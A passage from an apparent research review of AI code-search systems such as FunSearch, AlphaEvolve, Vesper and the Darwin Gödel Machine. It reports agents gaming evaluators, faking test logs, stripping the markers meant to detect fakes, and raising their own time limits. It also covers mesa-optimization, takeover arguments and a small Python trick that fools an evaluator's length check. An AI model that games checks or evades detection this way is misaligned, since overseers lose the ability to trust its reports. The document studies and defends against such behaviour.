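If someone finds an exploit in a program database, they can delete the program and its descendants. An exploit that the model has learned is harder to remove, because the model can write it again on a new task with an empty database. The first exploiting program in that run would have no suspicious ancestors. It would also be hard to classify as selected or deliberate, because selection during training produced the tendency and the model then applied it within a single call. Bounded episodes also offer less protection, because training on the results of earlier calls can change the weights that later calls use.

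### A coding agent in place of one edit

Vesper, which Ishibashi and colleagues used to compare coding agents with single edits, keeps the weights frozen but gives the model much more to do. The loop picks a parent, usually from the top fifth by score, and gives the agent a private copy of the whole project, including the evaluation code. The agent has up to an hour to work, during which it decides which functions to change and how to test them. It submits its code with a written account of what it tried.

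In some versions the agent can also query the database of earlier attempts, for example to find out why relatives of the parent program failed or what raised scores on another island. This lets the agent choose which old programs it sees, whereas in AlphaEvolve the loop selects them.

Access to the evaluator's code had a cost. Ishibashi and colleagues had a second agent, running the cheaper of their two models, review every scored program and bar exploits from becoming parents:

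| Model | Could query the database | Share of programs flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% |

These rates are more informative about the proposer than most exploit counts are. In an ordinary evolutionary run, one exploit can have hundreds of descendants. The flagged programs in Vesper had none, so the agents must have written most of these exploits independently. Even at the lower rate, a search would have a 98% chance of producing at least one exploit in its first 50 programs.

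Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more. The smaller model wrote fewer programs, but that can't explain why none were flagged as exploits, since at a rate of 7.8% about eight of its roughly 100 programs per run would have been exploits. The conclusion still calls for caution because the comparison covers two models on one task, with two runs each, and the reviewer was the smaller model, which may be worse at noticing the kind of exploit it would write.

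Without the reviewer, the larger model's searches returned total radii above 10 billion. The 26 circles have to fit inside a square of area 1, so their radii can't total more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers discarded every score above 3, which left a best result of 2.63599. The best valid scores don't support their claim that the reviewer improved the search. Adding the reviewer left the best score unchanged when agents couldn't query the database and lowered it slightly, to 2.63110, when they could. A reviewer may still be useful, because a cutoff at 3 would miss a program that got 2.64 by letting two circles overlap slightly.

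Larger teams of agents need even less specialized code around them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with general tools and a shared database. An earlier proof by dozens of agents relied on a tool called Prove2Me.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Vesper's agents work on a program for packing circles, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves the coding agent itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues test changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

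The search starts from a simple agent consisting of a frozen language model and Python code that builds the model's prompts and lets it edit files and run commands. The search repeatedly picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own Python code in response to tasks it failed. It then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if the agent can still edit code.

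After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights never changed, so the whole improvement came from readable code. Some of the changes were mundane, such as better ways to view and edit files. But the agents also began to generate several solutions to a problem and pick the best, so the search had produced agents that ran a small search themselves. Progress was worse when the starting agent made all the modifications, so the agents' changes to their own code apparently also made them better at modifying it further.

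The agents could not change the archive, the rule for picking parents or the benchmark. In another experiment, they could change part of the evaluator. Some agents had faked tool output by writing text that looked like the log of a successful test when no test had run. They later treated their code as tested because the log was in their context. The researchers made reducing this behavior a goal of the search. To detect faked output, the scoring function looked for special markers that the agent's own code added when it really used a tool.

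One agent removed the markers, so the detector could not find any fakes and reported success although the problem remained. The agents had explicit instructions not to change the markers, which makes an innocent explanation less plausible than for the missing characters in the cache rule. A model could still conceivably have removed them as clutter, and selection would have kept the change either way.

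The evaluator relied on evidence that the candidate could alter, as in the cloud task where programs submitted their own price list. The researchers found the change by reading the code in the archive. They could not have found it this way if the same behavior had developed in the model's weights, because no line of code would have been edited.

### Evolving the evaluator and the selection rule

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer can verify AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method in 0.7 milliseconds. By contrast, testing a fast-charging scheme on a physical battery takes about four days, and simulating a large computer network takes 11 to 27 hours. When evaluation is this slow, a search needs a *proxy*, a fast program that predicts the evaluation's result.

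A fixed proxy fails in the way extremal Goodhart predicts. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with a fluorescent protein whose variants other researchers had measured. Their proxy was trained on variants close to the natural protein. As the search moved further from that protein, predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

Their system, Janus, evolves the proxies alongside the programs. A language model writes each proxy as ordinary code and can build in knowledge of the field, for example that a network starts losing data abruptly once traffic exceeds its capacity. Janus then fits the numbers in the code to real results. In one test with only 12 labeled simulations, such a proxy located the onset of data loss with an average error of 0.5 steps, compared with 2.125 for the best conventional statistical model.

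Janus judges proxies mainly by whether their top choices include the programs that did best in real evaluations. It then updates each proxy's credit as its recommendations succeed or fail:

```
credit = (1 − α) · past score + α · recent record,    α = n / (n + κ)
```

Here n is the number of programs that the proxy helped recommend and that have since received a real evaluation, and κ sets how quickly the recent record gains weight. If κ were 5, the record would have half the weight after five evaluations and 90% after 45. Janus keeps separate credits for different groups of programs, since a proxy may be reliable for one design and useless for another.

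The proxies only determine which programs get a real evaluation, and a program must have one to become a parent or the final winner. On five design tasks, Janus achieved 99% of the improvement of a search without proxies while using 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average.

If a proxy overrates a program, the search wastes one evaluation. Underrating is harder to notice, because a good program that every proxy underrates may never be evaluated. Janus reduces this risk by also evaluating programs that are unusual or whose scores are uncertain. But the proxies can't correct flaws in the real evaluator. If it has a loophole, Janus will favor proxies that predict which programs exploit it, and the search may find the loophole sooner.

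*EvoX* (2026), one of the three evolutionary systems in the token comparisons, evolves the search strategy, which determines how the loop chooses earlier programs and what kind of change it requests. It keeps a strategy if the search makes progress with it. Some runs may find a much better strategy than others, which may explain why EvoX rose from last place to first on the cloud task when each system had 40 runs instead of one. Evolving the strategy makes selection pressure harder to calculate. FunSearch's formula applies to every run, but for EvoX, one would have to check the strategy in use at each point of each run.

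### Discoveries credited to reasoning

Some of the most important algorithms of late 2026 came from models working on a problem without an AlphaEvolve-style score. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of papers relied. The input to 3-SAT is a set of requirements, each of which mentions three variables that can be true or false. The question is whether the variables can take values that satisfy every requirement at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs time that grows at least like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's algorithm and a similar one from OpenAI take

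```
2^O(n · log log n / √log n)
```

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero, so for large enough n the algorithm beats any fixed c.

But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.97 for a million. An AlphaEvolve-style evaluator that timed programs on test problems would not have scored this algorithm higher, since its advantage appears only at sizes no computer could test. Something other than measured running time had to guide the search toward it, presumably the model's own judgment of which mathematical ideas were promising.

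According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and "no human input", and researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. In its provenance statement, Anthropic doesn't mention a program database or selection by score, and doesn't give the number of agents, the number of attempts or how many other problems the model had tried. The lack of human input establishes that people did not steer the work, but the 14 million tokens could have come from one long session with many summaries or from a hundred parallel attempts of which one succeeded.

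For comparison, each of Vesper's circle-packing searches had 40 million tokens, including text the model read. The amount of computing therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds of discovery very well.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Claude produced it in two sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using 31 million output tokens. It tried about 650 ideas that failed, and then about 60 subagents checked one another's work. This was a search in the ordinary sense, since Claude proposed, tested and rejected ideas, but it took place inside the model's own sessions. Claude was skeptical at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts", so people supplied some of the persistence.

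In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that three hours corresponds very roughly to 1–20 million tokens. They think this rules out the use of teams of 10,000 agents, which OpenAI had used before.

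| Discovery | Computing | Agents | Rejected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta function, Anthropic | 31 million output tokens | Two sessions, then about 60 subagents | About 650 ideas |
| 372 open problems, OpenAI | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, on average | Usually one | Most of about 4,000 problems |
| 3-SAT, Anthropic | 14 million output tokens | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them. This is selection too, and its strength can be estimated with the mathematics of independent sampling. If the model made one attempt per problem, keeping only the successes shifts the output by −ln(0.093), or about 2.4 nats, the same as choosing the best of 28 samples. Several attempts per problem would raise the figure, but selection this weak can't produce a long proof from blind guesses. Most of the proofs' quality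 must have come from within the sessions or from the model's earlier training.

The types of results also support this. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and most of the rest are general proofs. As with a cap set, one can often check and score a candidate counterexample directly. A half-finished general proof has no such score, but a reasoning model can abandon a weak idea partway through without one.

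Models have also taken over some of the checking. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the formal version of the 3-SAT result. But Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted by Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), that AI models wrote that version and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Models also compared the formal proof with the printed one.

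The transcript is the closest equivalent of a program database for a discovery made by reasoning. Anthropic published detailed transcripts of the zeta work, while OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for ten of its 372 results.

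## Arguments about where the dangerous optimization lies

A transcript full of failed ideas and a database of scored programs both record a search, but it isn't obvious that the same kind of thing did the optimizing in each case. This is partly because the word "optimizer" is ambiguous. By 2020, writers on AI safety had distinguished at least three meanings, which apply to different parts of a FunSearch run.

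### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two clusters. A *selection* process can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process can follow only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try several routes and keep the best one, and each turn it makes changes what it can do next.

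One can measure the strength of a selection process fairly easily by comparing its final choice with a random option from the same space. For the missile, one has to imagine what would have happened without its guidance, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

FunSearch involves both selection and control. The outer loop selects among many programs with known scores, and a bad program uses only a little of the budget. The bin-packing rule it evolves is a controller, because it places each item before the next one arrives and can't move it later to correct a mistake. The language model also behaves more like a controller, since it writes a function piece by piece and gets no score along the way.

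Demski adds that a good search needs some skill at control, meaning deciding what to evaluate next, because every evaluation uses up resources. The fewer resources each evaluation takes, the less of this skill the search needs. If there were only enough for one attempt, the search would become pure control. FunSearch needs little of this skill, since its evaluations take 30 seconds and it makes about a million proposals. AlphaEvolve's evaluations can take 100 hours of processor time, so more depends on the model's choice of what to try. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is close to the pure control case, since no practical timing test could have rewarded it. On this view, the more resources each evaluation takes, the more of the optimization happens in the model rather than the loop.

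### Systems that recover from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* by the behavior of the whole physical system, which tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the program still ends up at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

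FunSearch passes a similar test, since it empties half of its islands every four hours and the search recovers. Replacing its language model, Codey, with StarCoder also made little difference. But the target a run tends toward has to be defined loosely, as large cap sets in general, because only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-member cap set.

Flint also asks how cleanly a system divides into an engine and an object, and how small a change would give it a new target. FunSearch divides more cleanly than a tree does. Deleting many of FunSearch's programs would do little harm, while one wrong line in the evaluator could ruin the run. The target is very easy to change. In Google's service, leaving out a minus sign is enough to start a search for the slowest code.

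The engine in this case still includes the loop, the model and the evaluator, and Flint doesn't expect to narrow it down further. People can't earn money without a liver, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer of their bank balance. Similarly, if removing one part of AlphaEvolve makes the results worse, that shows the part is necessary but doesn't show that it is the optimizer.

### Optimizers that produce optimizers

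*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest definition of an optimizer: a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one.

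When one optimizer produces another, Hubinger and colleagues call the first the *base optimizer* and the second a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". Each has its own objective, and the two can differ. For example, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but people care about food, company and many other things, and some decide not to have children. The *outer alignment* problem is making the base objective match what people want, and the *inner alignment* problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

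In FunSearch, the outer loop is a base optimizer whose objective is the evaluator's score. It is less clear whether the evolved function is also an optimizer. In bin packing, the skeleton picks the available bin with the highest priority, which is a very short search with an explicit objective. People wrote that search, and the run evolved only the priority function that serves as its objective. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this kind of arrangement as a possible safety measure, because building search into a system reduces the need for it to develop its own.

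The objective can still differ from the intended one. FunSearch's Weibull rule for bin packing assigns priorities without counting bins. These priorities led to very few bins on the item sizes used in the search, but on other benchmarks the rule averaged more than twice the minimum number. An objective that agrees with the intended one only on the training data is called *pseudo-aligned*. This is a mild case because the rule handles one item at a time and does no planning.

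A FunSearch run also involves a second base optimizer, the training process that set the language model's weights before the run began. It is much harder to tell whether that process produced a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that there was no precise general definition of an optimizer and that researchers could see little of what happens inside a neural network.

The four answers below apply these and other older arguments to code search. Their authors were writing about other systems.

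### The loop

The argument for the outer loop is the simplest:

1. In FunSearch, only the loop uses the scores, keeps results between calls and favors some programs over others.
2. A process that does this can reach outcomes that no other part of the system aims at.
3. The dangerous optimization is therefore in the loop, and a harmless model doesn't make a run safe.

The evolved radio circuit supports the second premise, since the mutations weren't directed toward a radio and the researchers weren't trying to make one. But strong selection achieves little if the candidates are poor. In the test by Lehman and colleagues, random mutation never fixed all five planted bugs at once, while a small language model sometimes did. A page of selection code contains no knowledge of computers, chemistry or people, so the wide range of means must come from somewhere else.

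One could reply that natural selection has no knowledge either, and it produced brains. Selection does become powerful when it is repeated many times, as Demski illustrates with this example, but natural selection had billions of years, and Google's service stops after seven days or 100,000 programs. The reply works better for long searches that use little compute per step than for AlphaEvolve.

The loop strongly optimizes an incomplete score. It is persistent only in that it tries again after a failure. It contains no information about its operators, and nothing in it reacts if someone ends the process. Selection could still produce something that looks like resistance. If programs that disable their own time limit score higher, they will spread, just as Wilke's self-copying programs evolved to stop copying during tests.

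*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) argues that open-ended search has safety problems of its own, whether it uses evolution or another algorithm. FunSearch is related to such systems but more limited, because its evaluator stays fixed and its runs end. The argument would be more convincing for a loop that kept generating new goals for itself.

Exploits that appear without any accumulated selection count against it, such as those in Vesper, where flagged programs couldn't become parents.

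### The model

The second answer begins with the loop's ignorance:

1. A run can find only programs that the model is able to write.
2. Training selects a model for its outputs and doesn't check which aims produced them.
3. A capable model could therefore have an aim that differs from the user's and pursue it within a single call.
4. The danger is in the model, and the loop mainly gives it more opportunities.

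The Nikodym experiment supports the first premise. A hint about the size of the answer led to far better sets, although the loop was presumably the same.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. In training, a system whose objective is to press the button behaves identically to one whose objective is to light the lamp, so a reward for lamplight can't separate them. They also expect training to favor simple substitutes for the real objective, because substitutes save computation. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas avoiding pain requires no such calculation.

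*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related claim that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven and agent-like. These arguments explain why good behavior in training is incomplete evidence about a model's aims, but they don't establish that current models have hidden ones.

The obvious difficulty is that each model call is a bounded episode, so an aim that requires several steps seems to have no way to carry over to the next call. Hubinger and colleagues themselves think that being able to store information makes internal optimizers more likely.

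However, a frozen model has the same weights in every call, so a tendency can persist without memory. If a model writes a certain kind of code in 1% of its calls, that code will appear about 10,000 times in a run of a million proposals. Programs in the database also carry text, including comments, from one call to the next. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network that stores information across episodes was completely hypothetical. A program database gives any model a crude form of this storage, though people can read what is stored. So an aim could in principle survive between calls, but the recorded exploits can be explained without this.

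The model supplies the wide range of means, and its training may have strongly optimized it for an incomplete score. Persistence is harder to find in single calls than in long agent sessions, where a model can try another approach when one fails.

If exploit rates stayed the same when researchers changed only the model, that would count against this answer. Vesper's results instead support it, since the smaller model produced no flagged exploits. But a model that finds a loophole to raise its score is pursuing the aim the user gave it. Better evidence of a separate aim would be something the evaluator doesn't reward, such as the same unnecessary code in programs for unrelated tasks, even where it lowers the score. Almost all the exploits found in search runs raised the score. That counts only slightly against hidden aims, because researchers mostly inspect the highest-scoring programs, and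 a program that scored lower because it served another purpose would rarely be among them.

### The evolved program

In search mode, what AlphaEvolve evolves is itself an optimizer. This leads to a third argument:

1. An evolved search program goes on working after the model call that wrote it has ended, and anyone who has the code can run it again.
2. Safety measures around the loop, such as a sandbox and a fixed evaluator, don't automatically apply to the program later.
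3. The optimizer to worry about is therefore the one that leaves the run.

A rough calculation suggests that such programs do much of the optimizing. In the earlier example of 15 improbable changes, evolution made the finished program 10³⁰ times as likely, a gain of about 100 *bits*, or 100 successive halvings of the possibilities. The program behind the 48-multiplication method had to find 2,304 weights. Even with only three possible values for each, there would be about 10^1,099 combinations, and the valid ones are extremely rare. Measured against a random guess, the numerical search inside the program contributed far more bits than the evolution that improved it. Much of that search was a standard method already in the starting program, so it can't all be credited to the model or the loop.

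Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of when optimization moves into the product. Suppose a base optimizer has P bits to spend on a system that will face N different tasks, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend everything on fixed rules, which gives P/N bits per task. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building an internal search that contributes x bits to every task, and use the rest for rules:

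```
bits per task = (P − f(x)) / N + x
```

With P = 1,000, x = 20 and f(x) = 400, the result depends on N:

| Different tasks | Fixed rules only | Rules and an internal search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 140 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 |

The internal search is worth building once the number of tasks, N, is larger than the bits needed to build it divided by the bits it contributes to each task, which is 20 here. "Risks from Learned Optimization" therefore predicts that varied environments will produce mesa-optimizers. But if a search contributes more bits than are needed to build it, it is worth building even for a single task. This is probably true of AlphaEvolve's search programs, since a few hundred lines of code can try out constructions for 1,000 seconds.

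The same paper predicts that a preference for short programs will favor internal search, while a penalty on running time will discourage it. FunSearch has both, and its time limit rules out short programs that search by brute force. AlphaEvolve gives its programs much more time, and those programs do run internal searches.

A program isn't dangerous just because finding it took many bits of optimization. The weights of a matrix multiplication method can only multiply matrices, however improbable they are. Hubinger and colleagues would also distinguish these programs from the mesa-optimizers they worry about, which arise because internal search happens to help with some other task. They use the term *meta-optimization* when the task itself is to optimize, as in search mode, where the user asks for an optimizer and its objective is written in code that people can read.

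The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to that. Some of its agents began running small searches of their own without being asked, because this helped them fix software bugs. The agents can also call a language model and run commands, so the evolved code can act in many ways. Reading that code is of limited help, because it contains only instructions for using the model, and much of the agents' behavior comes from the model's weights.

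This answer barely applies to most current uses of AlphaEvolve. The scheduling rule in Google's data centers is a formula with no search in it. In mathematics, people usually want the construction and have little reason to keep running the program that found it. The answer would become more important if companies began to deploy evolved programs that search continuously and act on what they find. Repeated audits showing that such programs optimize for the intended objective through narrow means would count against it.

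### The whole system

The fourth answer denies that one part has to be the dangerous one:

1. Harm depends on what the objective rewards, which means are available and how much contact the results have with the world.
2. Different parts of a system can supply these.
3. One can't judge the danger by finding the optimizer and inspecting it alone.

Veedrac's 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues for this with a story. A user asks a very capable text predictor how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model, which has no wants or memory, suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

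In the story, a user runs the script, and the system it starts grows through repeated calls to the model. One call returns a suggestion to track the remaining time, others add error handling, and eventually one branch stores its results in a database and shuts down the less organized branches. The model's memory is no better than it was at the start. Veedrac writes that the system "is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". On this account, the danger comes from a model so good at general tasks that it can easily produce a harmful plan, which a few crude scripts can then carry out.

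Veedrac's script closely resembles an outer loop like FunSearch's. Both call a model that retains nothing between calls, run the code it writes and store the results. So if the story is plausible, frozen weights and bounded episodes don't explain why FunSearch is safe. FunSearch differs in that people wrote the loop, the evolved function can only rank vectors or bins, and the programs run in a sandbox without internet access.

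The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014), replying to the idea of a *tool AI*. A tool AI calculates the best action and shows it to a person to consider, as Google Maps does with routes. Holden Karnofsky, who popularized the idea, argued that such a system has no reason to trick anyone because it has no motivations and isn't trying to maximize anything. Bostrom objects that a sufficiently sophisticated search process may plan how to carry out the search, and that the plan might begin with acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes these passages.

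FunSearch has no opening for that because its search procedure is fixed, but an agent that manages its own session does. The AI Scientist took a very small version of the first step when it raised its own time limit, though perhaps without any plan.

Code search also blurs Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and acting. The evaluator has to run a program to score it, so thousands of programs may have run before a person sees the highest-scoring one. Reviewing that final program protects the people who use it, but it can't undo any effects the rejected programs had.

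An Alignment Forum commenter disputes Veedrac's separation of agency from optimization in *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*. The commenter says the essay presents a high-level intuition as an argument, and calls the claim that agency is independent of optimization power clearly false under any reasonable definitions. A practical objection is that if the danger belongs to the whole system, an engineer may not know where to begin addressing it.

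The complaint about usefulness is easier to answer, because the system view predicts that the same model will behave differently when the objective or the environment changes. In *EvilGenie*, the same Codex model hardcoded answers far more often when the tests were faulty. Only nine problems had faulty tests, but the increase is hard to explain if the danger lies entirely in the weights. If a model exploited evaluators at the same rate regardless of the loop, task or permissions, that would be strong evidence against the system view.

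The general claim that optimization can be separated from agency is harder to defend. In Veedrac's own story, the system becomes dangerous as its parts begin to coordinate, which sounds a lot like becoming an agent. But the argument about code search requires only the weaker claim that a system can acquire agent-like persistence from the code around the model.

### Will bounded systems stay bounded?

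If the arrangement of the parts matters more than any one part, it also matters whether people will keep the arrangement limited. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the habit of picturing very capable AI as the mind of a single goal-directed agent, and proposes a large collection of services as the alternative. He defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In this model, agents are "a class of service-providing products" and progress doesn't depend on them.

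An AlphaEvolve run fits the definition almost perfectly because it has one task, a limit on programs and days, and an output people can inspect. In a talk that EA Global published in 2018, Drexler described research and development as a set of relatively narrow technical tasks that AI could automate, which is close to how Google now sells the service. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought the report's model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways the report hadn't anticipated.

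Gwern argues that such limits are unstable for two reasons, the first of which is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, so competitors will be tempted to remove the overseer. In code search, the evaluator has already replaced step-by-step human review, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

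Gwern's second reason is that systems that choose their own actions also learn and reason better, because they can pick informative experiments and spend more effort on hard cases. An agent can always refrain from acting, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if a tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources, the best plan may be to use the tool as an agent, since the tool is one of those resources.

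The experiments on code search only partly support Gwern's argument. Vesper's agents clearly beat OpenEvolve's single answers, but the freedom to query earlier attempts didn't clearly help them. Smith's agent did worse with the full scientific method than independent attempts did. Gwern's proof that agents can't lose assumes they have learned when not to act, and these agents apparently hadn't.

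## Design choices that limit the risk

If the risk depends on how a system's parts fit together, the person who sets up a search controls much of it. That person decides which code the model may edit, how much of the evaluator it can see, and what a program can access while it runs. Most known safeguards began as fixes after a search exploited an evaluator, so the usual evidence for them is that a particular exploit stopped after the fix. Few teams have run the same search with and without a safeguard.

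### Limiting what the model can edit

Cheng and colleagues advise starting with small edits to a marked part of the file and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. This makes it harder for an edit to change the task itself. In the problem of placing models on chips, a full rewrite deleted the memory limit. Keeping the limit outside the editable part could have prevented this. If full rewrites are necessary, the researchers suggest first removing everything from the file that the search doesn't need. They also suggest limiting how many lines an edit can change, much as some reinforcement learning methods keep a model close to its previous version.

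Marking code as off limits protects it only if the outer loop enforces the limit, as the long search for cache rules showed. Google Cloud therefore tells AlphaEvolve's users to compare the code outside the editable block with the original after each edit. It also advises them to reject any program that contains certain names, such as `os`, `eval` and `setattr`, which let Python code use the operating system, run text as code or alter other objects.

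Code can behave differently even if nobody has changed a character of it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a mathematician recalls that AlphaEvolve created its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length". In Python, this can take as little as three lines:

```
class BigList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets 1,000, even if the list is empty. The program does this without changing the evaluator's code or using any of the names on Google's list. A safer evaluator would run the program in a separate process, accept only plain numbers or text from it, and do the counting itself.

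Restricting the model can also improve the search. In the cloud task, Cheng and colleagues found that a model with access to the simulator's internals wasted rounds on irrelevant details. They recommend showing the model only the function to improve and a few helper functions. The safest restrictions are in FunSearch's cap set skeleton and Google's Borg rule, where the evolved code can only rank options that are already valid, but few tasks fit that form.

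### Hiding the scoring code

Google Cloud also recommends putting the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see. This addresses deliberate exploits, because a model can't easily tailor a program to an evaluator it has no information about. It does little against selected exploits. Some of FunSearch's programs exploited the evaluator even though the model never saw it.

The evidence that hiding the evaluation code reduces cheating is indirect. Vesper's agents could read the code, and those running the larger model often exploited it. But Ishibashi and colleagues didn't run the same agents without that access, so we can't tell how much of the cheating the access caused.

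There is better evidence that hiding the evaluator needn't make the results worse. Peng and colleagues hid the evaluator and its test cases from their agents in two tasks, bin packing and scheduling jobs on machines. The agents knew how the test cases were generated, so they made similar ones and experimented on those. With each of three models, the agents' programs performed better on average than OpenEvolve's, both on the hidden cases and on new ones.

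A related choice is how much feedback to give the model. On the spot instance problem, Cheng and colleagues reduced costs by 7.7% when the model received only the overall cost and by 13.0% when it also received the five worst scenarios. A detailed breakdown of every scenario gave a reduction of only 10.2%, which they attribute to overfitting. If they are right, withholding some of the results improves the programs and makes them harder to tailor to the tests.

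### Constraints and penalties

Many evaluators subtract a penalty when a program breaks a rule:

```
objective = score − w · penalty
```

Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a rule enforced by a penalty if breaking it still improves the score. If missing a delivery deadline saves $50 and the penalty is $20, the search will favor schedules that miss it. A $100 penalty prevents this, but not a violation that saves $150. In Vesper's unreviewed runs, exploits reached total radii above ten billion, and hardly anyone would have set a penalty that high in advance.

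Google Cloud advises raising the weight w substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that break the rule are invalid regardless of score. That statement reaches only the model, so the evaluator has to reject these solutions too. Otherwise, the outer loop will keep any that score highly.

Discarding a program because it breaks a rule can lose a good idea. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead. In one of their tasks, a program hit the 600-second time limit, but after repair it ran in 2.6 seconds and was the best of the run. In another, repairing a syntax error led to a final score 1.1 times as high.

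One can keep these programs as parents without ever letting them win. If valid programs always have a value of zero or more, the evaluator could use this rule:

```
if valid:   score = value
otherwise:  score = −1 − size_of_violation
```

Every valid program then beats every invalid one, and reducing a violation still improves a program's score. Similarly, some AlphaEvolve users guide the search with a heavy penalty for violations but separately track the best score among valid programs.

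A hard constraint excludes only the violations that the evaluator's code detects. An evaluator that tests only a few points will accept a function that violates the constraint between them.

### Testing the winner again

A held-out test addresses overfitting and luck. The clearest evidence for this comes from *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026), which used the same evolutionary loop on two versions of one problem, ranking hotels for customers of a travel site.

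In the first version, the model could edit only the formula the ranking program uses to learn from its errors. Scores rose steadily during the search. But on about 60,000 held-out customer searches, the best evolved formula beat its starting point by only 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance alone would easily produce. Random search with the same budget did at least as well. Most components of the formula changed the score by less than 0.005, while the small sample used for scoring had a measurement error of ±0.007 to ±0.009, so the search was mostly selecting formulas that had scored well by luck.

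In the second version, the model could also choose what information about each hotel to use and how to combine several ranking methods. This time about 70% of the gain carried over to the held-out data, and all three runs beat a carefully tuned standard method. A search that is allowed to edit too little of the code may therefore find only improvements that fit noise in the data.

Patel and Patel suggest a quick test before starting a code search, which is building one improved program by hand and checking that its gain is at least 2.5 times the measurement error. A larger scoring sample also helps. Increasing it from 1,600 to 6,000 customer searches halved the error and tripled the gain that survived.

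*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar shortfall when researchers used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved probes improved less on test data than the researchers had expected from the search results, and the search also exploited its evaluator.

Google Cloud combines held-out data with simpler checks. It recommends fixed random seeds, which make a score reproducible but let the search adapt to those seeds. The final test should therefore use new ones. Running a program twice on the same input catches programs that rely on random luck. A program that finishes within microseconds probably returns a hardcoded answer.

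New data won't expose a gap in the evaluator itself. The program that scheduled three of 300 transactions would presumably do the same with a new batch and score just as well. Oved and colleagues needed separate checks to catch this program and the false prices. They reran a program only if it would beat the best one they had already verified, which took about six reruns per search instead of 200. They recommend storing each program's coverage (the share of the task it completed) during the run, which would have made the reruns in their audit unnecessary.

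A held-out set also loses its value if people keep using it to choose between programs, because it then becomes part of the search. Patel and Patel submitted their final program only once to the hidden test of an old public competition. The program would have finished 20th of 340 teams, ten places above their tuned baseline.

### Isolation, limits and records

Isolating a program can protect the computer it runs on and the evaluator's verdict. FunSearch's sandbox protected the computer by cutting off internet access, but it didn't fully protect the verdict, since one program found the correct answer in memory and altered it.

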